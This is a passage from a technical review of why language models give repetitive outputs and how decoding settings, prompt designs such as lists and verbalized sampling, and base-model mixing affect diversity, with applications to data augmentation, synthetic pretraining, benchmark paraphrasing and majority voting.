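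The effect of temperature also depends on the training stage. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether a story was closer to another by the same model or to one from a different source. For the fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B, the share of stories judged closer to the model's own work fell from 99.2 to 76.9 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. After preference training, temperature made little difference. Changing top-p between 0.85 and 1 had no consistent effect on any version. The difference between the training stages fits the calculations above if preference training widens the gaps between scores, although the judge agreed with human readers only 77 per cent of the time.

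In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a higher temperature made outputs more diverse, but reasoning in English at temperature 2.0 produced only about as much diversity as reasoning in a mixture of languages at 1.0. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), which studied conversations between models, found that conversations moved furthest in meaning at intermediate temperatures. Temperature 2 sometimes made separate conversations more alike, perhaps because incoherent text gives the models nothing distinctive to develop in later replies.

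Most of these results concern ideas and plots, and temperature may affect wording more. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled the Olmo 3 base model at temperature 0.6 instead of 1.0, its lexical diversity fell by 18 per cent and its semantic diversity by 11 per cent. They also raised top-p from 0.7 to 0.95, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives some reason to expect that raising the temperature would diversify paraphrases more than stories. However, the successive paraphrases that Wang and colleagues collected still alternated between two forms at temperature 1.5.

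Some recent models don't let users change the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Claude 4.7 Opus and Claude 5 Sonnet in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The service ignores these settings, so someone who asks for temperature 1.5 may get an ordinary reply and wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol has no temperature setting either.

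### Penalties for repeated words

OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide covers the presence penalty, which Cegin and colleagues used with gpt-3.5-turbo, and a related frequency penalty. If token j has a score of uⱼ and has already appeared cⱼ times in the reply, its new score is

uⱼ − cⱼ × (frequency penalty) − (presence penalty, if cⱼ > 0)

The presence penalty lowers a token's score once, however often the token has appeared, while the frequency penalty grows with each repeat. Suppose the frequency penalty is 0.5 and a list of paraphrases has already used "cancelled" six times. The score of "cancelled" drops by 3 nats, which divides its odds by about 20, so the next paraphrase may well use "scrapped" instead. But the same penalty applies to "airline" and "flights", and a good paraphrase may need both.

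As with the lists from gpt-3.5-turbo, neither penalty carries over to a separate call, so neither can stop a hundred calls from opening with the same words.

### Searching for several sentences at once

Beam search tends to return near-copies because it keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step, and most of these grow from the same beginning. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) divides the partial sentences into groups to avoid this. At each step, the first group picks its tokens as usual, and each later group picks with a penalty on any token that earlier groups have just picked at that position.

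In tests on image captions, translation and questions about images, the method gave more varied lists than ordinary beam search. Penalty strengths between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most tasks, while much higher values made the output ungrammatical.

Vijayakumar and colleagues tested models that predate chat assistants, and the method would add less diversity if the distribution were peaked. Suppose each group holds one candidate, and a token's score drops by 0.8 for every earlier group that chose it. In the mild example above, the favourite token leads each alternative by 4.5 nats, so the first six groups would open with it and the seventh would choose another. With a gap of 14 nats, the first eighteen groups would open with the favourite.

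The penalties also apply only within one search. The method is not random, so repeating a request returns the same list, and anyone who wants forty paraphrases has to generate all forty in one search.

### Bringing the base model back in

Temperature flattens all preferences alike, including the useful ones. If a chat model's base version is available, its probabilities can show where more than one continuation is natural. Peeperkorn and colleagues use them in a method they call conformative decoding, which chooses each token as follows:

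1. The chat model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. Top-p sampling at 0.95 discards the tokens that the chat model considers unlikely.
3. For each remaining token, the software computes γ log p(chat) + (1 − γ) log p(base), with γ at 0.5.
4. It turns the results back into probabilities and draws a token.

With γ at 0.5, the odds between two tokens are the geometric mean of the two models' odds. If the chat model prefers the first token by 9 to 1 and the base model has no preference, the result is 3 to 1, or a 75/25 split. Sampling from the chat model alone at temperature 2 gives the same result. The methods differ when the base model has a preference. If it favours the second token by 4 to 1, the combined odds fall to 1.5 to 1 in favour of the first. If it also prefers the first token by 9 to 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

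(Anyone implementing this should check the direction of γ. In the published formula a higher γ gives the chat model more weight, but the text says that a higher γ increases diversity. At 0.5 it makes no difference.)

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on stories from five small chat models. Stories written from the same prompt became significantly more varied for four of the models, but not for Llama 3.1 8B, whose lexical diversity fell slightly. Measured across all the prompts together, diversity rose for every model and quality held steady. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the gains modest. The second step limits them because top-p discards every other token whenever the chat model gives one token a probability of at least 95 per cent. The base model then has no influence, so the method has least effect where collapse is worst. Mixing the two models before truncation added more diversity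 in early trials but often produced poor text.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by switching between the base and chat models instead of averaging them. In the best version of its method, BACo, the chat model supplies punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, the base model is used whenever its own top choice has a probability below a threshold. Nudging, an earlier method for improving base models, does nearly the reverse and uses the chat model when the base model is uncertain. In practice, BACo's base model contributes most at the start of a reply, where chat models have lost the most variety.

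When BACo was set to match min-p's average quality, 15 per cent of its outputs were clearly different from one another, compared with 8 per cent for min-p and 5 per cent for top-p. Human raters also preferred BACo's outputs to the chat model's for both quality and diversity. Switching between two chat models, rather than between a base model and a chat model, helped very little, which suggests that the variety comes from the base model.

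For paraphrasing, the results are less clear. Wang, Yang and colleagues paired eleven measures of diversity with two of quality, and recorded which methods reached combinations of the two that no other method could beat. On the semantic measures of diversity, BACo accounted for 41 per cent of these combinations and the chat model at various temperatures for 29 per cent. On the lexical measures, the chat model accounted for 49 per cent and BACo for 25 per cent. The researchers attribute the chat model's lexical lead to long, poor outputs at high temperatures, which inflate counts of distinct words. That is probably right, although BACo is still strongest at varying meaning, which a paraphrase doesn't need. Diverse beam search accounted for 0.3 per cent overall.

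Both methods need two models running side by side and access to their token probabilities, so they cannot be used with chat models whose developers have not released the base version.

### When random wording changes the meaning

None of these settings can separate synonyms from errors. Suppose that in the airline sentence the model gives "cancelled" a probability of 0.9 and gives ten alternatives, including "scrapped" and "delayed", 0.01 each. Temperature 2 with truncation raises each alternative to about 5 per cent. "Scrapped" is a good paraphrase and "delayed" is false, but no cut-off based on probability can keep one and drop the other, because they have the same probability. If a sentence has three steps where one such error is possible, the share of paraphrases with a changed meaning rises from 3 to about 15 per cent.

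In one experiment, reported in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote news articles at different temperatures. The rewrites at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 had similar features, but those at 1.2 tended to contain fewer numbers and names. A fluency check could miss this loss, because a rewrite that omits the number of cancelled flights, for example, may still read well.

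Added randomness may change the content of a paraphrase as well as its wording, and instruction tuning may make this worse. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that semantic diversity rose with entropy per token, and that the relationship was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue instead that a higher temperature mostly alters surface phrasing. Neither study tested paraphrases, where the source sentence should constrain the content more than an open question does.

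A more careful approach would add randomness only where it does little harm. *Control the Temperature* (2025) traces the errors that high temperatures cause in mathematics to a few critical positions, and samples selectively to protect them. In a paraphrase, the critical positions would be names, numbers, negations and the main verb. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) instead has the model state an intent at a high temperature before it writes the text. In a test on news stories, this gave more coherent reader comments at the same level of diversity. For a paraphrase, the intent could be a grammatical plan, such as putting the cause first. Sampling the plan at a high temperature would vary the construction, and writing the paraphrase at a lower one would protect the facts.

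## Asking for variety in the prompt

Changing the prompt changes the probabilities the model produces, which decoding settings can only reshape. Even someone who can't set the temperature can therefore get more variety by asking for several answers at once or by changing the request from call to call.

### Why a list repeats itself less

If a paraphrase has a probability of 54 per cent, two separate calls will both return it 29 per cent of the time. In a list, the probability of each item also depends on the items before it:

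P(y₁ … yₖ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, including the instruction to make the items different. Lists of alternatives rarely contain the same item twice, so the favourite's probability should drop sharply once it has appeared. If it drops from 54 to 1 per cent, only about one list in 200 will begin with the favourite twice.

Zhang and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that always gives its single most probable reply. If asked for one paraphrase, it returns the same sentence every time, but if asked for five, it returns the same list of five paraphrases. Asking for a list can therefore help even when the output distribution has collapsed completely, though repeating the request then adds nothing.

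Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared three ways of getting several worked solutions to GSM8K problems from five Qwen3 models. The models wrote solutions in separate calls, in a single list, or one per call with the earlier solutions pasted into the prompt. Distinct word sequences made up 33 to 48 per cent of the total with separate calls, 66 to 73 per cent with lists and 60 to 70 per cent with pasted solutions. The arithmetic steps also became more varied, so the models were not only rewording the same calculation.

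The figures for lists somewhat overstate their variety, because smaller sets have less room for repetition. The list prompt did not say how many solutions to write, and the models averaged only two to four, compared with four or five for the other methods. The gain from pasting in earlier solutions is more reliable because those sets were about as large as the ones from separate calls.

Accuracy usually stayed within four percentage points of that for separate calls, but it dropped much further in two cases. Qwen3-14B fell from 94 to 73 per cent with pasted solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 89 to 73 per cent with lists. Some of the loss may come from answers the software failed to extract.

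### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

Jang and colleagues studied the difference between single answers and lists in the most detail. They gave GPT-4o seven target distributions and made 200 separate calls for each at temperature 1. The model matched the target only when the target was to give the same answer every time. For each of the other six, one answer made up at least 94 per cent of the replies.

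One target was to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model answered 1 in all 200 calls. It followed the rule against 2, 3 and 4, which a single answer can satisfy, but not the even split between 1 and 5, which requires a set of answers. When the 70/30 split between A and B became 30/70, the model switched from always answering A to always answering B.

For the 70/30 target, the token scores of the top two answers were 6.5 nats apart when the prompt did not mention a distribution and 14.75 nats apart when it did. Asking the model to vary its answer made it more certain of one answer, probably because it treated the more likely option as the correct one. The gap was 3.75 nats with three options at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and more than 16 nats with five unequal options.

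Asking for a random choice without a target hardly helped:

| Request | Favourite answer | Share of 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| An integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| An integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| A coin flip | heads | 85% |
| A letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |

When the prompt forbade 42, the model never gave it, but its answers were still unevenly spread, with 52 per cent of them 37. Forbidding the most common paraphrase could similarly make another one dominate.

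Newer models differ a great deal in how much their answers vary. When asked for an integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in every call, while GPT-5.4 returned 59 different numbers. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11 per cent of its answers.

### The role of post-training

To find out whether post-training causes this, Jang and colleagues compared three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their base models on five targets. The average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the chat model for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. However, the Llama chat model matched a 70/30 target better than its base model did.

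The base models received three worked examples and the chat models received none, so part of the difference could come from the prompts. In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed. They took the difference between the weights of the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The distance from the target was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.29 with half, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125 per cent.

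More training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained on trillions more tokens but not instruction-tuned, had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the original base model's. In the OLMo 2 family, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

### Ten attempts to fix it with a prompt

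Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on GPT-4o, again with five targets. The first eight asked for one answer per call.

| What the prompt did | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Stated the task plainly | 0.52 |
| Reported the model's own lopsided results and asked it to correct them | 0.47 |
| Apologised for unclear earlier instructions | 0.48 |
| Described the problem as another assistant's | 0.50 |
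| Named mode collapse and asked the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Gave 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Asked for silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Gave an explicit sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| Asked for a list of 20 example answers | 0.03 |
| Asked for the probabilities, from which a program then drew | 0.03 |

Under the explicit procedure, the model had to choose a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For a 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A, but the model wrote only numbers between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. On the target with five unequal options, the model gave the answer that its number corresponded to in only 20 per cent of replies.

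Longer lists came closer to the target. A "list" of one answer had a distance of 0.30 to 0.60 from the target, depending on the task, much like an ordinary request. With five answers the distance was at most 0.20, and with twenty it was at most 0.08. In five newer models, lists of twenty had a distance of at most 0.05 on every task.

The items in these lists are not independent draws. For each target, Jang and colleagues compared ten separately generated lists and found nearly the same answers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The model was constructing a sequence with the right proportions. For coin flips, it mostly alternated between heads and tails.

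This is a warning for anyone who plans to collect paraphrases by repeating the same request for a list. It may overstate the problem, because there are many more ways to write five paraphrases than sensible ways to arrange heads and tails. In the 39 lists that researchers collected from gpt-3.5-turbo for each sentence, only about 10 per cent of the paraphrases were exact duplicates, although a presence penalty was on.

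### Simulated survey answers

The same failure affects the use of language models in place of survey respondents. Some researchers describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question and treat the reply as one draw from the answers such people would give. Jang and colleagues tested this method on GPT-4o with 100 invented people and 100 questions from American opinion surveys, each with a five-point scale.

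The researchers repeated a subset of 100 combinations of invented person and question 50 times each. The answer never changed in 57 of them, and in 80 the same answer came back more than 90 per cent of the time. Over all 100 questions, the simulated answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 when a single prompt asked for the whole distribution of answers without any invented people. On the 25 questions where the single prompt's estimates were worst, its distance was 0.34, still below the 0.49 for the simulated answers.

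Making the invented people more representative, by matching them to the demographics of each question's actual respondents, did not help, and the distance stayed at 0.48.

For studies that need a separate answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt between calls. They shuffle the answer options, choose one of three phrasings of the question and change where the person's description appears. These changes reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. In a test on 13 of the questions, shuffling the options alone gave 60 per cent of the improvement, and changing the phrasing alone gave 56 per cent. Changing only spaces, punctuation and an introductory phrase gave 13 per cent.

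The added variation seems to reflect the people described, at least partly. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans became more like those in the real surveys, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. This comparison matters because a flatter distribution would often look better than a collapsed one even if the added variation were noise.

### Rewording the request

One can reword a request for a paraphrase, even though it has no answer options to shuffle. Jang and colleagues tested rewording on the five open survey questions that had drawn varied answers from Llama 3.1 8B, using that model and three other chat models of similar size. They made 200 calls with a fixed prompt, 200 with one of ten rewordings chosen at random, and 200 with changes only to spaces and punctuation.

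Rewording the prompt raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98 nats, or about 2.7 times as many equally common answers. Changing spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.01 nats. When Qwen3-8B named a city of residence, rewording raised the effective number of answers from 1.5 to about 11. The gain was largest where the fixed prompt gave the least varied answers. In two cases where the answers were already very varied, rewording reduced the variety.

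For each reworded prompt, one answer can still be much more likely than the others. If ten prompts each always produced the same answer, but the ten answers differed from one another, their combined entropy would be 2.3 nats. This hardly matters to someone collecting paraphrases, except that the number of useful rewordings limits the gain.

Rewording a paraphrase request may also have less effect than rewording a survey question. In the experiments on successive paraphrasing, choosing at random between "paraphrase", "rephrase" and similar instructions did not stop the text from alternating between two forms. An instruction that changes what counts as a good answer, such as "begin with the airline" or the crowdsourcing studies' ban on overused words, should have a larger effect than a synonym for "paraphrase".

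### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text. They propose a prompt called verbalized sampling, which asks for five responses with a probability for each and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. A variant limits each response to a probability below 0.10, which directs the model towards less common answers.

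Sending the prompt six times and keeping all five responses from each reply gives 30 responses. If only one is needed, a program can pick it at random, either with equal probability or according to the stated probabilities. A second version of the prompt asks the model to reason first, and a third asks for five more responses in each later turn of the same conversation.

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity on poems, stories and jokes as asking for one response per call. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from it as smaller ones. When asked five times for a joke about cars, one model gave the same joke about a fork in the road each time, but it gave five different jokes with verbalized sampling.

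Zhang and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling at each stage of post-training in a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45 per cent. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 21 per cent after SFT and 11 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered much of the variety that DPO had removed, but the poems were still less varied than the base model's.

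The probabilities may not be the important part of the prompt. In a human study, 30 people per task rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced over 90 per cent of the gain in variety for jokes, but for poems and stories most of the gain came only when the prompt asked for probabilities. Paraphrases are as short as jokes, and several fit easily into one reply, so a plain list may produce most of the gain for them too.

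Later comparisons are less favourable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) concluded that, on simple questions, it did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o's coverage score was 90 per cent with the plain request and 84 per cent when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B scored slightly higher with probabilities, at 90 per cent rather than 89.

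Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling with recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because they tuned the number of items per list and collected up to 512 responses per prompt. On current models, a well-chosen list length seems at least as important as asking for probabilities.

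### What the stated probabilities mean

The main evidence that the stated probabilities reflect something real comes from asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. Its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the relative frequencies of the states' names in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12). But there are only fifty states and their names are easy to count, while no comparable count exists for the possible paraphrases of a sentence.

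Zhang and colleagues also prove that a reply with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution, while a plain list can at best represent a uniform distribution over its items. The proof assumes that the probabilities the model states are right or nearly right, but doesn't show that this happens in practice. A chat model could write "0.20" next to a paraphrase that it returns in 54 per cent of separate calls, because it generates the number as text rather than reading it from its token probabilities.

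This is a minor problem for paraphrasing, because most users want different wordings and have no target frequencies. *Sample What You Say* (2026) covers the opposite case, where someone needs answers in particular proportions and more diversity is not a substitute for matching them.

The format of the reply may also affect variety. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were asked to name a colour, a tree and so on, their answers varied less if the reply had to follow a structured format. That is a reason not to request single paraphrases in JSON, a standard data format, unless the software needs it. JSON did no harm when Jang and colleagues requested a whole distribution, presumably because the same reply contained all the alternatives.

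### How long the list should be

Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality declined when they asked for too many responses in one list, so they asked for five in creative writing and twenty for short factual answers. Geng and colleagues explain that a model can write only so many options before they become poor or redundant. In their experiments, lists worked best for short answers and less well for stories.

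The one direct test for paraphrases, in *Mind the Language Gap*, compared requests for 2, 5 and 10 and found no significant difference in how close the paraphrases were to the source sentence. Average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings, stayed between 0.85 and 0.95. Asking for ten paraphrases of a short sentence therefore seems safe. The averages could still hide some decline among the last items in a list, and embeddings can miss small changes that matter, such as "every" becoming "most".

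In the same project, precise constraints worked better than general ones. Its sentences contained slots for groups of people, and a paraphrase that turned a plural into a singular produced errors such as "a men". Telling the models to keep the original grammatical number did not reliably prevent these errors. Having the model identify the number first, and then stating that number in the paraphrase prompt, worked much better.

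### Leaving the choice to a program

A model that lists good options may still choose badly among them. Geng and colleagues therefore leave the choice to a random number generator. Their method, Gacha Decoding, has three stages:

1. The model names several decisions that will shape the answer, such as the setting and the narrator of a story.
2. For each decision in turn, the model lists options that fit the choices already made, and a program picks one with equal probability.
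3. The model proposes several complete plans based on these choices, the program picks one, and the model writes the answer.

About 55 responses from this method covered as much variety as 256 from plain lists when Claude Opus 4.8 answered open-ended chat requests. Geng and colleagues counted only responses whose quality was at least 95 per cent of the average for ordinary responses, so that bad answers would not inflate the score.

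The program had to choose from the model's list of options. When the model chose instead, it favoured options near the middle of the list, and the effective number of distinct responses fell from 10.6 to 5.3. The method also worked with greedy decoding because the program supplied the randomness, whereas plain lists became much less varied.

Another approach puts a random string in the prompt and tells the model to base its answer on the string. This also brings in outside randomness, but the string doesn't specify which features to change. In the same test, this approach needed about 38 times as many responses as Gacha Decoding to cover the same amount of variety.

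For a paraphrase, the decisions could be which part of the sentence comes first, how to express the cause, and how formal to be. Four options for each of the first two and three for the last would give 48 plans. Geng and colleagues did not test paraphrasing, and some combinations would be awkward. The extra calls would also be hard to justify for one short sentence.

### One sentence, three ways

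Suppose someone wants forty paraphrases of "The storm forced the airline to cancel every evening flight." Assume, as in the earlier twelve-token example, that at each step the most likely token has probability 0.95 and one synonym has the remaining 0.05.

Forty identical requests would return about 14 different wordings, with the favourite appearing about 22 times. All of them would have the same construction, because only single words vary. If the favourite were "Because of the storm, the airline cancelled all its evening flights", most of the others would replace a word or two, for example "cancelled" with "scrapped".

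A user could request a list with a prompt such as "Write ten paraphrases of this sentence. Use a different sentence structure for each and keep every fact." The reply should contain ten different wordings and several sentence structures. Sending the prompt four times gives between 10 and 40 different paraphrases, depending on how much the lists overlap. Pasting the earlier lists into each new prompt would reduce the overlap.

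With varied instructions, each request asks for one paraphrase but specifies its form:

- Begin with the airline: "The airline had to cancel all its evening flights because of the storm."
- Use a noun instead of "cancel": "The storm led to the cancellation of all the airline's evening flights."
- Join two clauses with "so": "There was a storm, so the airline had to cancel every evening flight."

The model's most likely answer differs for each instruction. With ten instructions, each with the same token probabilities as above, four calls per instruction would give about 27 different wordings.

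| Method | Requests | Different wordings | Constructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, repeated | 40 | about 14 | 1 |
| The same list request, ten items each | 4 | 10 to 40 | several |
| Ten instructions, four calls each | 40 | about 27 | up to 10 |

These figures are calculated from the assumed probabilities, not measured, but they show where each method gets its variety. Asking for a list takes the least compute, and it can be combined with varied instructions. For example, every paraphrase could start with the airline in one list and with the flights in the next.

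Instructions about form can also introduce errors. When asked to begin with a time, the model may write "Last night, the storm forced the airline to cancel every evening flight", although the original does not specify which evening.

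## What this means for applications that need varied outputs

Many uses of language models rely on each extra answer adding something new, such as another training example or another vote. When most of the answers are the same, they add much less than the same number of varied answers would, as happened with the simulated survey respondents. How much this matters depends on the application, and some benefit from repetition.

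### Training a classifier on paraphrases

A developer with few labelled examples can ask a model to paraphrase each one, then train a classifier on the larger set. This method, called data augmentation, relies on each paraphrase still fitting its label and giving the classifier a new wording of the same thing. An exact repeat only gives the existing wording more weight.

Wang and colleagues tested whether less predictable paraphrases make better training data. They trained classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort AG News articles by topic. They enlarged the training set with five rounds of paraphrasing, choosing either the most or the least predictable candidate in each round and paraphrasing it in the next.

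| Added training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.1% |
| Most predictable paraphrases | 83.8% |
| Least predictable paraphrases | 84.4% |

The less predictable paraphrases did better, but only slightly. On the standard AG News test set of 7,600 articles, the difference in accuracy between the two sets of paraphrases would be about 46 articles. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, and training the same classifier again with a different random seed might change the accuracy by a similar amount. Their periodicity scores don't support their explanation either. The scores should lie between 0 and 1, but they are listed as 3.38 and 4.15, with the higher score for the paraphrases that supposedly repeat less.

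When less predictable paraphrases lose meaning, this does little harm if the label is a broad topic, because an inaccurate paraphrase of a match report is still about sport. The loss would matter more if the label depended on a detail, such as whether a customer wants to cancel a booking or change it.

Extra variety may not help much for news topics. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) compares paraphrasing by language models with swapping individual words, which takes less compute. On AG News, the two methods gave similar accuracy in 344 of 424 comparisons, and paraphrasing was better in 66 of the rest. On a second news dataset, swapping words was better in 106 comparisons and paraphrasing in 23. Paraphrasing usually did better on other kinds of text. A model that keeps returning one sentence with a word or two changed is more or less swapping words,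 so its repetition probably reduces accuracy only slightly on news and more on other text.

### Rephrased text for training language models

Developers also rephrase web pages and reference works to get more text for training language models. Each new version needs to teach the model something the earlier ones did not. Several experiments show that the gains level off as the number of versions grows.

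In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 164,000 web documents. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each document as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times, at temperature 1. The loss on unseen web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then seemed to level off. By their estimate, the original recipe would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss.

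Short texts seem to reach this point sooner. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which fine-tunes models on individual facts about companies, accuracy began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact. A single fact leaves less room for rewording than a whole document, although the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

Other ways of generating text from the same documents keep improving results for longer than paraphrasing does. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles and then tested it with obscure questions about them. It answered 7 per cent correctly before training, 16 per cent after repeated training on the articles themselves and 26 per cent after training on paraphrases. With generated questions and answers, it reached 48 per cent. The best method, at 66 per cent, was to have the model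 propose different ways to study each article, such as making a timeline, and then write a text for each one. Each method of generating text produced about four billion words.

Lin and colleagues think paraphrasing levels off because a model can paraphrase a document in only a limited number of ways. Their paraphrases did overlap heavily in wording, but so did the generated questions and answers, which raised accuracy far more, so repeated wording can't be the whole explanation.

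When Kim, Kotha and colleagues joined all the rewrites of a document end to end, instead of shuffling them among other texts, the gain rose from the equivalent of 1.48 times as much real text to 1.64 times. The rewrites were no more varied than before, so part of the earlier plateau came from how they were arranged in training. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, observed that rewrites often differ in style but cover the same topics. They added an instruction to focus on a particular question about the document, and varied the question between rewrites. This made the texts more varied in both wording and meaning, and accuracy rose faster as the amount of text grew.

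The variety missing from these rewrites was therefore partly in their content. Mode collapse in wording is a less convincing explanation, because a document contains a limited number of facts and even a very inventive paraphraser would eventually run out of useful things to add. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) avoids this limit by asking a model to describe how pairs and triples of people, places and ideas in a text relate to each other. Accuracy on questions about 265 articles and short books rose from 39 to 56 per cent and was still improving at 455 million tokens. Rephrasing the same texts with three fixed prompts raised accuracy more slowly, though the researchers stopped that test at 38 million tokens.

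Paraphrases can also help just by preventing overfitting. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), models improved for about 20 exposures to the same text and then got sharply worse. With nine paraphrases included, they kept improving for about 40 exposures. Models with 1 billion parameters did not benefit. Larger training batches, which include more general text, prevented most of the damage without paraphrases.

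SmolLM2's varied exercises made better training data than Qwen 3's uniform ones, which is some evidence that a repetitive generator does harm. Across the generators in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, more rigid formatting was only weakly correlated with lower performance (−0.29). SmolLM2's instruction tuning had also included rewriting, which may explain some of its advantage.

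### Rewording benchmark questions

Researchers paraphrase test questions to find out whether a model's answers depend on the exact wording. This works only if the paraphrases cover the ways people would really ask. If the paraphrases are nearly the same, a model can pass even if its answers would change with more varied wording.

The largest such test cited here is in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). For each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases in a single list, and 34 models then answered the originals and the paraphrases. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 did worse, five did about the same and one did better. The models'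 ranking hardly changed.

The share of questions with changed answers kept growing up to the fifth paraphrase, so further wordings would probably have exposed more changes. Repetitive paraphrases could miss such changes. If each new wording has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing the answer, five different wordings will reveal a change on 23 per cent of questions. If the five are only two wordings with minor edits, they will reveal a change on 10 per cent.

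The average probably understates sensitivity for another reason. Six of the 34 models scored about 24 per cent, with nearly identical results on every benchmark, which suggests that they almost always chose the same option number and so counted as perfectly consistent.

Some features of the test could instead exaggerate sensitivity. Lunardi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the tested model has to choose the correct continuation of a passage, so completing the passage first could change the question. The researchers plan to check paraphrases by hand and to try wordings from real users. Until someone does this, it is hard to say whether the measured sensitivity is too low or too high overall.

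Anyone running a similar test could specify how the wordings should differ, for example by asking for one short version, one formal version and one that puts the background first. A person should then check a sample of the paraphrases, since one that changes the correct answer makes a good model look too sensitive to wording.

### Voting and choosing the best answer

In majority voting, a program asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. It works best when the attempts make independent mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, n attempts are worth only

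n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which applies this formula to competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6. More attempts don't help much, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

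The formula describes how stable the vote is, not whether it is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the correct one 40 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 101 attempts is then right only about 2 per cent of the time, because voting amplifies the model's mild preference for the wrong answer.

Karouzos and colleagues measured both effects with 16 attempts per question. On GSM8K, voting added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy and only 0.4 to the Olmo 3 Think model's. This comparison overstates the harm from collapse, because the Think model already solved 93 per cent of the problems on one attempt and had little room to improve. Even with voting, the base model was still less accurate than the Think model.

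A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems. One went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the other was the Think model with its reasoning switched off. The first model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the second. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy, as one would expect if their most common answer was often the misconception.

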